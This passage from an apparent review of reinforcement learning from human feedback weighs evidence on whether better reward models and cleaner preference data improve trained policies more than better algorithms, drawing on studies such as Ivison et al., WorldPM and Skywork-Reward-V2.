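The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are much harder to separate. With the smallest proxy, the researchers' statistical tests don't distinguish them, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits slightly better. With larger proxies and exact labels, the tests favour the square root. The two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 pairs, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by only about 4% of its total rise. The experiment is good evidence that returns on preference data are logarithmic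 or slower, and modest evidence for the square root in particular.

The difference hardly matters for a laboratory's budget. On either curve, going from 30,000 pairs to 300,000 helps no more than going from 3,000 to 30,000, and it costs ten times as much. The 2,000-pair threshold also does not appear in these results. The ten points for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy lie close to one smooth curve, even though the smallest training set had 600 pairs. Better pretraining may be the reason, since the older proxies were GPT-3 models with as few as 3 million parameters.

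Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the number of pairs and the variety of prompts grew together. We therefore can't tell from the experiment what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts, or spreads the same number over more prompts. On the four prompts the researchers examined, the gold scores weren't normally distributed and had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The curve fits anyway, which is mildly reassuring about the assumption of normality.

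As in the earlier experiments, the labels came from a reward model rather than people, and this time nobody trained a policy. Best-of-n and reweighting work on responses the starting model had already written, and the proxies were trained on responses from that same model. PPO, by contrast, gradually produces text the starting model would almost never write, which is the kind of text the proxies saw least in training. The researchers say human preferences and real policy training should be tested next. No outside group seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

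## Gains from better reward signals compared with gains from better algorithms

The marginal version of the claim is that effort spent on the reward should improve the trained policy more than the same effort spent on the optimizer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest experiment on this question. Starting from one policy, it separately varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. All its models were based on Meta's Llama 2 and are now old, and later work has complicated several of the results.

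### Four changes to one model

The starting policy was Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations. The researchers tested each policy on 11 benchmarks in six categories (factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following) and averaged the category scores. The starting policy averaged 56.8.

They first trained it with DPO on 14 public preference datasets, which gave averages from 51.5 to 61.0. Eight of the 14 lowered the average or raised it by less than half a point. The worst dataset came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two models' responses. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which alone took 5.6 points off the average. The best was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses on several aspects and the mean of those scores decided which response won. When the researchers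 used GPT-4's single overall score instead, the average fell by 0.7 points to 60.3. The strength of the models that wrote the responses mattered much less than the choice of dataset, as subsets with responses from strong, middling and weak models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5.

The researchers then compared DPO with PPO on five of the datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs.

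| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The gap between the best and worst dataset is 6.3 points with either algorithm. However, the PPO runs took their training prompts from the same dataset as the reward model, so the PPO column mixes the effects of better labels and better prompts.

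Finally, they tried to improve the reward model by making it bigger (70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion) and training it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 preference pairs. They judged each reward model by its RewardBench score and by how much the starting policy improved on benchmarks that need long answers when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses. Then they trained a policy against each reward model with PPO.

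| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | GSM after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The 70B model trained on UltraFeedback nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain and raised GSM accuracy by 5 points, but the overall average rose by only 0.6. The mixture raised the 13B model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points but made the trained policy slightly worse.

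On maths, PPO captured only part of the improvement that the reward models made possible. With best-of-16, both 70B reward models raised GSM accuracy from 46% to about 67%, so they were about equally good at picking out correct answers. The PPO policies trained with them scored 58.0% and 51.5%. Best-of-16 has an advantage because it gets 16 attempts at each test question and the PPO policy gets one. But the training prompts also held PPO back. When Ivison and colleagues trained on problems from GSM's own training set instead of general prompts, their best policy reached 62%, which closed part of the gap.

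The same method did not work for general performance. Adding maths and coding prompts to the general ones lowered the average score by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models.

### What the order of importance means for the claim

Ivison and colleagues find that data has the largest effect on performance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and prompts. People on both sides of the argument can cite this ranking, depending on what they mean by reward quality.

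Preference labels reach a PPO policy only through the reward model, so they can be counted as part of reward quality. Counted that way, the reward side accounts for the 6.3-point gap between datasets, compared with 0.7 points for the algorithm. This fits Meta's and Nvidia's practice of paying for new preference data. With the labels held fixed, a reward model five times bigger added 0.6 points, half of what switching from DPO to PPO added on the same data. So if reward quality means the reward model alone, the marginal version of the claim fails for this policy and these tests.

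The 6.3 points overstate the advantage of better data, though, because they compare the best dataset with the worst, while the 0.7 is an average. The median score across the 14 datasets under DPO was 57.2, so a team with a typical dataset would gain 3.8 points by switching to UltraFeedback. That is still about three times the 1.2 points that PPO added on UltraFeedback. But a team already using UltraFeedback would have to find or collect a better dataset, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would help or cost.

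It's also unclear whether PPO's advantage comes from the algorithm. Unlike DPO, PPO uses a reward model trained on the same labels to score new responses that the policy writes during training. The researchers' change of algorithm therefore also adds a reward model, and a defender of the claim could reasonably attribute the 0.7-point gain to that model.

The ranking also depends on how the average weights each score. On UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with PPO raised the reasoning score by 1.1 points and the coding score by 1.8. Replacing the 13B reward model with the 70B one then raised reasoning by 1.9 and lowered coding by 0.4. A team that cared mainly about reasoning would therefore rank the reward model above the algorithm, while a team building a coding assistant would rank the algorithm first.

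All of these differences are small enough for chance to matter. Ivison and colleagues give no error bars, but their appendix reports a PPO run with the same set-up as the 62.2 policy that averages 61.7. If the same recipe can vary by half a point, the 0.6-point gain from the larger reward model may be close to zero, and the 0.7-point gain from PPO is more believable only because PPO did better on all five datasets. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 5-point gain on GSM.

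### Seventeen algorithms with the reward model held fixed

Ivison and colleagues tried only two algorithms. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google compared seventeen, by their own count, in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), using more than 3,500 training runs. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy to summarize Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answer the prompts in HH-RLHF, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model scoring its outputs on both tasks. For summarization, they also tried a rules-based reward that combines a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

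The researchers gave each algorithm the same tuning budget. After consulting the methods' developers, they picked three settings per algorithm, such as the learning rate and the weight on the KL penalty, and tried three values of each. They then used a reward model to measure how often the tuned policy's response beat the starting policy's on 200 prompts. The table gives the win rates for some of the algorithms, as judged by a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model and, in brackets, by a 2-billion-parameter one.

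| Algorithm | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% (65%) | 68% (63%) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% (66%) | 69% (64%) |
| DPO | 69% (62%) | 69% (67%) |
| IPO | 69% (66%) | 51% (48%) |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% (64%) | 58% (52%) |
| PPO | 58% (54%) | 59% (57%) |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% (32%) | 42% (36%) |

REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. It raises the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score minus a baseline, which is an expected score. Best-of-n cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of its own samples.

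The spread in win rate between algorithms is 40 points on summarization and 27 on HH-RLHF, but it includes methods like deep Q-networks, which were developed for video games and made the policy worse. For a team using PPO, the relevant figure is the gain from switching to GRPO, which is 17 points on one task and 9 on the other. With 200 prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the leaders on HH-RLHF are statistically tied and PPO is probably behind them.

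The ranking of algorithms depends heavily on the task. IPO is among the leaders on summarization but barely beats the starting policy on HH-RLHF. The ranking also depends on the judge. GRPO leads summarization with the larger judge but ranks slightly below IPO and REINFORCE with the smaller one. The best settings also changed with the reward. On summarization, DPO did best with a KL weight of 0.05 under the rules and 0.30 under the learned reward model, so a team that replaces its reward may need to tune the algorithm again.

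The 7B judge is also unreliable, with an accuracy that Spangher and colleagues put at 70%. If its mistakes were random, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the comparisons. GRPO won 75%, and several other policies came within a point or two of 70%. Chance could explain GRPO's result, and the judge may be more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to measure it. But the Gemma judge also likely shares some preferences with the Gemma reward model used to train the policies. Spangher and colleagues report that some policies got high rewards while collapsing into repetition, including one example that repeats the same word fragment over and over.

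This experiment can't show whether the reward or the algorithm matters more, because it reports no win rates for the policies trained on the rules-based reward. It does contradict the impression that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. It also reverses Ivison and colleagues' ranking of PPO and DPO, but the two studies used different versions of DPO. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that gathers new preferences during training, so it gets fresh feedback as PPO does.

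### Later comparisons of algorithms

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K, the maths benchmark mentioned above. None of the runs used a learned reward model, so they show only how much algorithms differ when the feedback is reliable.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% accuracy, against 49.1% for DPO and 38.7% for SimPO, a DPO variant that normalizes for response length and doesn't use a reference model. With the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%, and DPO scored 83.9%. The larger tests left out GRPO because of its computing needs. Much of the reversal between DPO and SimPO seems to come from formatting, since the score counted only answers in the expected form. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% by this standard and 62.9% when a more lenient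 program extracted its answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems that the policies hadn't trained on, the 19-point gap between the best and worst algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters shrank to half a point.

Li also trained 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and found that none significantly beat the original. The two best variants beat DPO by about 4 points, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of that size. Repeated runs of one variant typically differed by about 2 points, and Li used a strict significance threshold to allow for the 19 comparisons. Five runs per variant could therefore reliably detect only gaps of 6 points or more, so Li's estimate of 1 point is too optimistic.

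*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with DPPO, which limits the size of policy updates differently, using the same public learned reward model for both. DPPO reached a higher reward, and reached it faster, in two settings with different policies and prompts. This shows that DPPO is the stronger optimizer, but not that its policy is better, because reward keeps rising even after quality has peaked. The Qwen3-4B policy trained with DPPO did have a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2, but the judge there is also a language model.

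### Later comparisons of reward models

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia ran the opposite experiment on a much larger policy. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one algorithm and three different reward models. The algorithm, REINFORCE Leave One Out (RLOO), compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Two of the reward models were trained on a new set of about 40,000 human-labelled comparisons, one on the English-language parts (general questions, science and coding) and the other on the multilingual part. The third was Nvidia's previous best reward model. Arena Hard and WildBench are sets of difficult user requests.

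| Policy | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLOO | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| With the multilingual reward model | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| With the previous reward model | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| With the English reward model | 87.0 | 60.0 |

On Arena Hard, the choice of reward model changed the result by 17 points, far more than the error margins of about 2. All three reward models started from 70-billion-parameter Llama models, so the gains come mostly from the data, as they did for Ivison and colleagues. However, Wang and colleagues trained each policy on the same prompts as its reward model. The policy with the multilingual reward model therefore trained largely on Chinese, Korean and other non-English prompts, which may explain some of its poor results on these benchmarks.

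They chose RLOO because earlier work at Nvidia had found that it did substantially better than PPO and DPO with similar reward models and preference data. So they had already made a large gain from the algorithm before they made these gains from reward models.

When there is less room to improve, a better reward model can fail to improve the policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), policies trained with PPO improved as the reward models went from bad to decent, but results were similar for all reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the reward model that produced the largest true gains under RLOO depended on the starting policy. A single ranking of reward models and algorithms would have to average over these cases, and nobody has shown that the average would be much use to a particular team.

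### Tuning, cost and judges

Equal tuning is hard to arrange even for researchers who try. Spangher and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of trials, but PPO has more parts that can go wrong. The extra setting they tuned for PPO was the sampling temperature, so the trials didn't cover the network that predicts scores. Ivison and colleagues found that training became severely unstable when they saved time by using slightly outdated predictions from this network. Their study may instead favour PPO, since they put considerable work into their PPO implementation and took most of the DPO settings from earlier research. Li used fixed settings throughout, and at 1.5 billion parameters two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%. The lower score probably reflects bad settings more than a bad method.

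Tuning also makes it difficult to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the algorithm. Ivison and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325 for the 70B reward models, because policies trained against them could move further before quality fell. Results with the 13B reward model got worse at the lower penalty. If the penalty only determines how far along its curve a policy stops, as Gao and colleagues found, then any improvement from this retuning should count as part of the gain from the better reward model. A researcher who kept the old penalty would underestimate that gain.

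Training time, like the gains, varies by method. Training a policy on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO. With PPO it took 3 days on 256 chips, after about 10 hours to train the reward model, for a gain of 1.2 points. PPO spent more than 95% of its time generating responses. A larger batch of prompts cut one run from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the score by 0.6 points, the same amount the 70B reward model had added. A team with limited computing could therefore lose the benefit of a better reward model by speeding up PPO.

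DPO takes about as long on 60,000 good preference pairs as on 60,000 bad ones, so better data hardly changes the training cost. The expense is in collecting the data. The English part of Nvidia's dataset has about 32,400 comparisons with at least three annotators each, or more than 97,000 human judgements, and the science and coding annotators needed relevant degrees or work experience. A team that downloads the dataset pays none of this, so each point of improvement is much cheaper for it than for a laboratory that needs labels for its own products. None of these studies puts annotation and computing costs on one scale.

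Benchmarks with model judges bias the comparison towards whichever method optimizes the reward hardest. Ivison and colleagues continued training their best PPO policy for three passes over the prompts instead of one. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, kept rising, so a team using only that benchmark would have chosen the longest run. But accuracy on GSM peaked after one pass, and the score on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as a minimum length, peaked after half a pass. GPT-4 had also labelled the UltraFeedback pairs used to train the reward model, so the reward model had learned the preferences of the benchmark's judge.

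The same problem may inflate Nvidia's results, since language models also judge Arena Hard and WildBench. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on pairs in which only one response is correct. When both responses were short, the English reward model preferred the correct one 84.6% of the time, but when the wrong one was longer, this fell to 59.8%. The multilingual reward model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English reward model, which was misled by length far more often, produced the policy that model judges rated highest. The difference in prompts could explain that, but so could judges that share its bias toward long answers. Only human ratings of the trained policies would distinguish the two explanations.

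## Improving reward models with more and cleaner preference data

Nvidia's gains on Arena Hard came mostly from new preference data, and the investment version of the claim assumes that laboratories can keep buying such gains. *Llama 2* offered early grounds for optimism. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the preference data as it accumulated and tested them on held-out pairs from the same collection effort. Accuracy had not levelled off with either data or model size, even with more than a million comparisons, and Meta took this as a sign that further annotation would help.

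A curve that is still rising doesn't show how much the next million pairs will add, and under the formula from Aouad and colleagues, growth is at most logarithmic. Because the test pairs came from the same collection effort as the training pairs, the reward models may also have learned the habits of one group of annotators rather than what people in general prefer.

### Fifteen million pairs from a question-and-answer site

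Paying people for many more comparisons is expensive, so *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers in Alibaba's Qwen team, used votes that people had already cast for free on public forums. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different vote totals (upvotes minus downvotes) and marked the one with the higher total as preferred. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. StackExchange, a network of expert question-and-answer boards, gave the best results on all five benchmarks. Training only on its mathematics board worked almost as well as training on the whole site, so much of what makes an answer preferable seems to carry over between subjects.

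The researchers then built about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, sorted into three groups.

| Test sets | What the pairs test | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3) | Spotting polished answers that contain planted errors, drift off topic or are incomplete | Loss fell steadily at all three model sizes |
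| Objective (6) | Recognizing correct answers in coding, maths, knowledge and instruction following | The 72B model improved on all six, the 7B model on some, the 1.5B model on none |
| Subjective (3) | Matching Chatbot Arena votes, trained annotators' choices and GPT-4's choices | No steady improvement at any size |

The 7B model got worse on some of the harder objective tests as its data grew, so more data of this kind can harm a small reward model.

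Style explains part of the flat subjective result. Early in training, the reward model was right about 82% of the StackExchange pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one, because it was using length as a shortcut. With more data, its accuracy on the second kind rose slowly while its accuracy on the first held steady, so the finished model relied less on length. But Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stops favouring them scores lower.

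When Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on the Arena votes and the trained annotators' choices, but more training data still didn't help. The correction also rescales each model's scores to fit the test set, so simple overconfidence can't explain the flat curves either. The researchers suspect that StackExchange voters' preferences conflict with other judges' in further ways, but leave the question open.

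The result also depends on how one measures subjective quality. When the reward models picked the best of 256 responses from a small Qwen model, the 72B reward model's picks kept improving on Arena Hard until about 10 million training pairs, but peaked on AlpacaEval after only 600,000. Arena Hard instructs its judge to value concise answers, while AlpacaEval's judge picks the better output, and without a length correction its scores track length closely.

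Data at this scale therefore helps most with tasks such as maths and coding, where developers have the least need for a reward model. An automatic check can grade a maths answer or run a program's tests, as the researchers point out, but nobody can write such a check for tone or judgement. They conclude that reward models for subjective questions need better annotation methods more than extra pretraining data.

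### A head start for small datasets

The forum-trained model can also be fine-tuned further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72B reward models on three smaller datasets, starting from either the ordinary language model or the version trained on forum votes. The table gives accuracy without and with the forum training, after the style correction.

| Fine-tuning data | Chatbot Arena votes | MATH | RM-Bench code |
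|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 60.8 → 69.3 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1 → 66.9 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 67.3 → 70.2 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1 → 68.9 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 72.2 → 73.5 |

Training on forum votes first helps most when the fine-tuning set is small. (The paper reports relative gains, so it lists the 8.6-point rise on code as 14%.) But fine-tuning on 800,000 RLHFlow pairs without forum training gave better results in every column than fine-tuning on 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs with it. The two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the 15 million free forum votes didn't make up for having less data of the right kind.

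The Qwen team also used GRPO to train QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, against each of two 72B reward models. Both reward models were trained on the same in-house preference data, but one was trained on the forum votes first. The policy trained against that one scored higher on all five internal tests, with gains ranging from 1.1 points on open questions to 7.9 on code, and 2.1 points higher on Arena Hard. Scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval barely differed. The researchers report no error margins, and the internal tests follow Arena Hard's method, including its use of a model as the judge.

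### How many labels are wrong

Pooling the existing public datasets doesn't help much, as we would expect if subjective preferences depend more on annotation than volume. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined, and averaged the scores over seven benchmarks. The best single dataset gave 69.4 and the combination 68.9. HelpSteer3, with about 40,000 human-labelled pairs, gave 68.2, almost as much as a public mixture of 700,000 pairs. The worst dataset was the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, at 44.8.

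The low score for HH-RLHF fits what a different group, Liu and colleagues, had found in *Elephant in the Room* when they used GPT-4 to relabel the dataset. The relabelling also gave an estimate of the dataset's noise. The table counts the pairs on which GPT-4's four verdicts were consistent.

| Part of HH-RLHF | GPT-4 agreed with the original label | GPT-4 reversed it | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
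| Training set | 51,714 | 20,938 | 29% |
| Helpfulness test, base | 1,706 | 539 | 24% |
| Helpfulness test, online | 584 | 479 | 45% |
| Harmlessness test, base | 799 | 485 | 38% |

The researchers also removed 3,604 training pairs. In most of these, GPT-4's judgments were tied two to two. In the others, the preferred response was toxic, the two responses were identical, or one was empty. They discarded 903 of the 2,307 harmlessness test pairs because the preferred response was toxic.

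The online subset comes from models that Anthropic had already trained with feedback, so the two responses in each pair are probably both decent and hard to tell apart. This is a problem for labs that keep collecting pairs as their policies improve, because the new pairs may be the hardest to label reliably.

A reversal doesn't prove that the original label was wrong, because the prompt told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while Anthropic's annotators had judged one or the other depending on the subset. The template also always placed the originally preferred response first. Language models often favour the first option, which would make GPT-4 agree with the old labels too often and hide some errors.

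GPT-4 also makes mistakes, so the true share of bad labels in HH-RLHF could be much lower or higher than the 29% it disagreed with. When the Skywork researchers had a group of strong language models relabel pairs that people had checked carefully, the models matched the human label on 75% of the objective pairs and 63% of the subjective ones. A judge with that error rate would disagree with a perfect dataset about as often as GPT-4 disagreed with HH-RLHF.

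Cleaning the data helped the trained models somewhat. Liu and colleagues ran DPO on the original and cleaned data and scored the resulting policies with Starling-34B. On the mixed test set, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model improved from −10.1 to −9.4 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from −9.3 to −9.0. For comparison, the scores of their PPO policies trained with the worst and best reward models had differed by 1.0. But Starling-34B was itself trained on AI feedback, so it may well score policies trained on GPT-4's labels higher for that reason alone.

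Careful human annotation seems to produce labels that are less influenced by style. In the WorldPM experiments, correcting for style changed the results a lot on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset for which several trained annotators rated each item under written guidelines.

### From 40 million pairs to 26 million

The Skywork researchers tried to apply that level of care to a dataset too large to pay people to label. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used a small amount of human work to decide which to trust. The process has two stages, the first of which involves people.

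1. Language models write a short description of each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a user would want from a good response, and a guideline for judging it.
2. Annotators check the descriptions and decide which response is better. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. Their verdicts form the gold set.
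3. The researchers train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on pairs labelled by language models, which form the silver set, and test it on the gold set.
4. They look for unlabelled pairs that resemble the reward model's mistakes, judging similarity by the conversation and its description.
5. Several language models label those pairs. Each sees similar gold pairs with their human labels as worked examples and judges the pair repeatedly, and the researchers combine the verdicts.
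6. The new labels go into the gold and silver sets, and the next round begins.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 4 depends on $p$, the probability that the current reward model gives to the human verdict:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Each gold pair the reward model gets wrong adds 8 similar pairs. A pair it gets right with $p = 0.6$ adds 4, and one with $p = 0.9$ adds 1. Labelling therefore goes mainly to the kinds of pairs the reward model gets wrong or is less sure about. Eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs.

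The second stage uses no human annotators. The researchers train a gold reward model on only the human-verified pairs and use it alongside the best reward model from the first stage. Language models judge a public pair, as in step 5, only if the best reward model disagrees with its label. The researchers keep a pair if its label agrees with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models. This process keeps 26 million of the 40 million pairs.

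To check the filter, people judged a random sample of its decisions. They agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and with 92% of its rejections. Two older public reward models, used as filters in the same way, reached only 71% and 60%. The curated data is clearly cleaner, though people would still disagree with roughly one in seven of the labels the filter kept.

Because the rejected labels were often wrong, the researchers tried reversing them and putting those pairs back. An 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks when trained on the 26 million pairs, and 88.6 when the reversed pairs were added.

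### What curation added that quantity did not

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage with different kinds of curation, using an early version of the data with 16 million pairs. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks (RewardBench 2 did not exist yet) as the number of pairs grew.

| Training data so far | No curation | Filtering by AI only | Human-guided filtering | Human-guided, with reversed labels added |
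|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| After round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| After round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| After round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Without curation, eight rounds of extra data added 2.2 points. Another 12 million uncurated pairs in the second stage then left the reward model no better than the seed model. With human-guided curation and reversed labels, the same rounds added 10 points. Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human examples, produced only a small part of that gain.

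In a closer look at the first round, having language models filter the new pairs improved the score by 0.1, which could be chance, while having people filter them improved it by 2.3 over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over plain AI labelling, at almost no cost.

Another experiment varied how the annotators worked. The seed score of 71.0 rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 with the AI-written descriptions, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Annotators used a different batch of pairs for each method, and reward models trained on those batches beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from plain annotation is too small to count as an improvement.

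This may be the paper's most important finding for anyone with an annotation budget, because much of the world's preference data comes from plain annotation. Paying more people to glance at two responses may gain nothing. The finding also supports the WebGPT commenter's case for slow, careful comparisons.

More data helped once the labels were good. The finished 8B reward model averages about 86 on the same six benchmarks, compared with 79 for the one trained on the filtered data at the end of the first stage. The comparison is rough because the finished model used a later version of the data. Going from the 80,000 seed pairs to about a million added 8 points, and going from there to 26 million added about 7, so the growth looks logarithmic or slightly worse.

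The choice of base model mattered about as much. On the same 26 million pairs, an 8B reward model averaged 79.3 when built on Qwen3 and 85.8 when built on Llama 3.1. Within each family, larger models always did better. Changes to the loss function did not help in the one family the researchers examined, public reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, where the model with the plain Bradley-Terry loss had the best average.

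Curation also raised the subjective score, which training on forum votes hadn't improved much. The 8B Llama reward model matches 77.3% of the Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 68.9% for the best 72B model in the WorldPM experiments (with a style correction).

There are two reasons for caution about these scores. First, the annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they couldn't decide, and the researchers suspect that the data does so well partly because benchmark pairs also have one clearly better response. A reward model can do well on such pairs and be poor at close calls. Second, although the researchers removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, reward models can still learn a benchmark's general style from similar data. On an internal human-labelled set, the 8B model agreed with the human verdict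 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o, which is reassuring if those labels didn't come from the same annotators and protocol.

### Policies trained on the curated reward models

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues trained two small policies against four of their reward models. The table gives each policy's average over Arena Hard (two versions), MT-Bench and WildBench.

| Reward model | Average on seven reward model benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
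|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The order is the same in both columns, and the best policies slightly beat the official chat versions of the two models, which scored 40.2 and 51.2. The weakest reward model made the Llama policy worse than it had been after supervised training. So better data did improve the policy here, at least on these benchmarks.

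All four benchmarks use language models as judges, and no people rated the policies. The researchers also took the prompts for training the policies from the same pool of preference data as the new reward models' training pairs. The new reward models had therefore learned from conversations much like the ones they were scoring, an advantage the older ones probably had to a smaller degree. A fairer test would use prompts that none of the reward models had seen.

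### More prompts or more responses to each prompt

A team with a fixed budget must also decide whether to spread its labels over more prompts or over more responses to each prompt. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues did not settle this. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI varied the two separately. They trained reward models on 11,000 maths questions, with model-written solutions labelled correct or incorrect. One series used all the questions and sampled 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions to each. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of them.

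The two series include datasets of the same size. For example, one has five solutions to each of 11,000 questions and the other has 40 solutions to each of 1,375, which both come to 55,000 examples. At every matched size, the reward model trained on more questions was better at picking correct answers on a 500-problem test, and its advantage was larger when choosing among 64 answers than among 4. More questions probably help because new problems bring new mistakes, while 40 attempts at one problem repeat the same few.

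The experiment covers only maths, and its labels record whether an answer is correct. Nobody has shown that the same result holds for preferences about helpfulness or tone. If it does, following the advice would add little to a laboratory's annotation costs, because annotators need only slightly longer to judge a new prompt than a familiar one.

Hou and colleagues also tried labelling each step of a maths solution, by sampling completions from that step and recording how often they reached the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels chose better answers in maths than one trained only on final answers. Results were mixed on coding and graduate-level science questions, where it had no step labels to learn from.

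In their PPO and GRPO runs, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one trained on the same data raised the policy's average on five benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.6 points, while switching between PPO and GRPO changed it by at most 0.3. All of these differences are small, as reinforcement learning raised the average by only 1.3 to 3.2 points in total. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. The researchers guess that the larger one had fitted the noise in the preference labels. That agrees with the WorldPM results, in which bigger models helped much more reliably on questions with right answers than on matters of taste.

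Other kinds of scaling helped little. When the researchers trained one policy on more than 200,000 prompts, its reward kept rising, but its maths and coding scores levelled off early. With the 32B reward model, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B one. The researchers suspect that inaccurate reward models are the cause, which would support the ceiling version of the claim. But a stronger policy also has fewer mistakes left to fix, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

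### What the labels cost

The Skywork researchers are unusually open about costs. They report that each human-checked pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At those prices, the labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. This estimate excludes AI labelling fees and the researchers' own unpaid labelling, but it is still far below the sums Lambert quotes for human preference data.

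The saving comes from reusing public pairs, which already had responses and first labels. The researchers first tried writing new responses to the collected prompts but couldn't afford it at this scale. A laboratory that wants pairs from its own current policy, as Meta did, has to pay for both the responses and the labels, and the two responses in each pair may be much harder to tell apart than those in an old public dataset.

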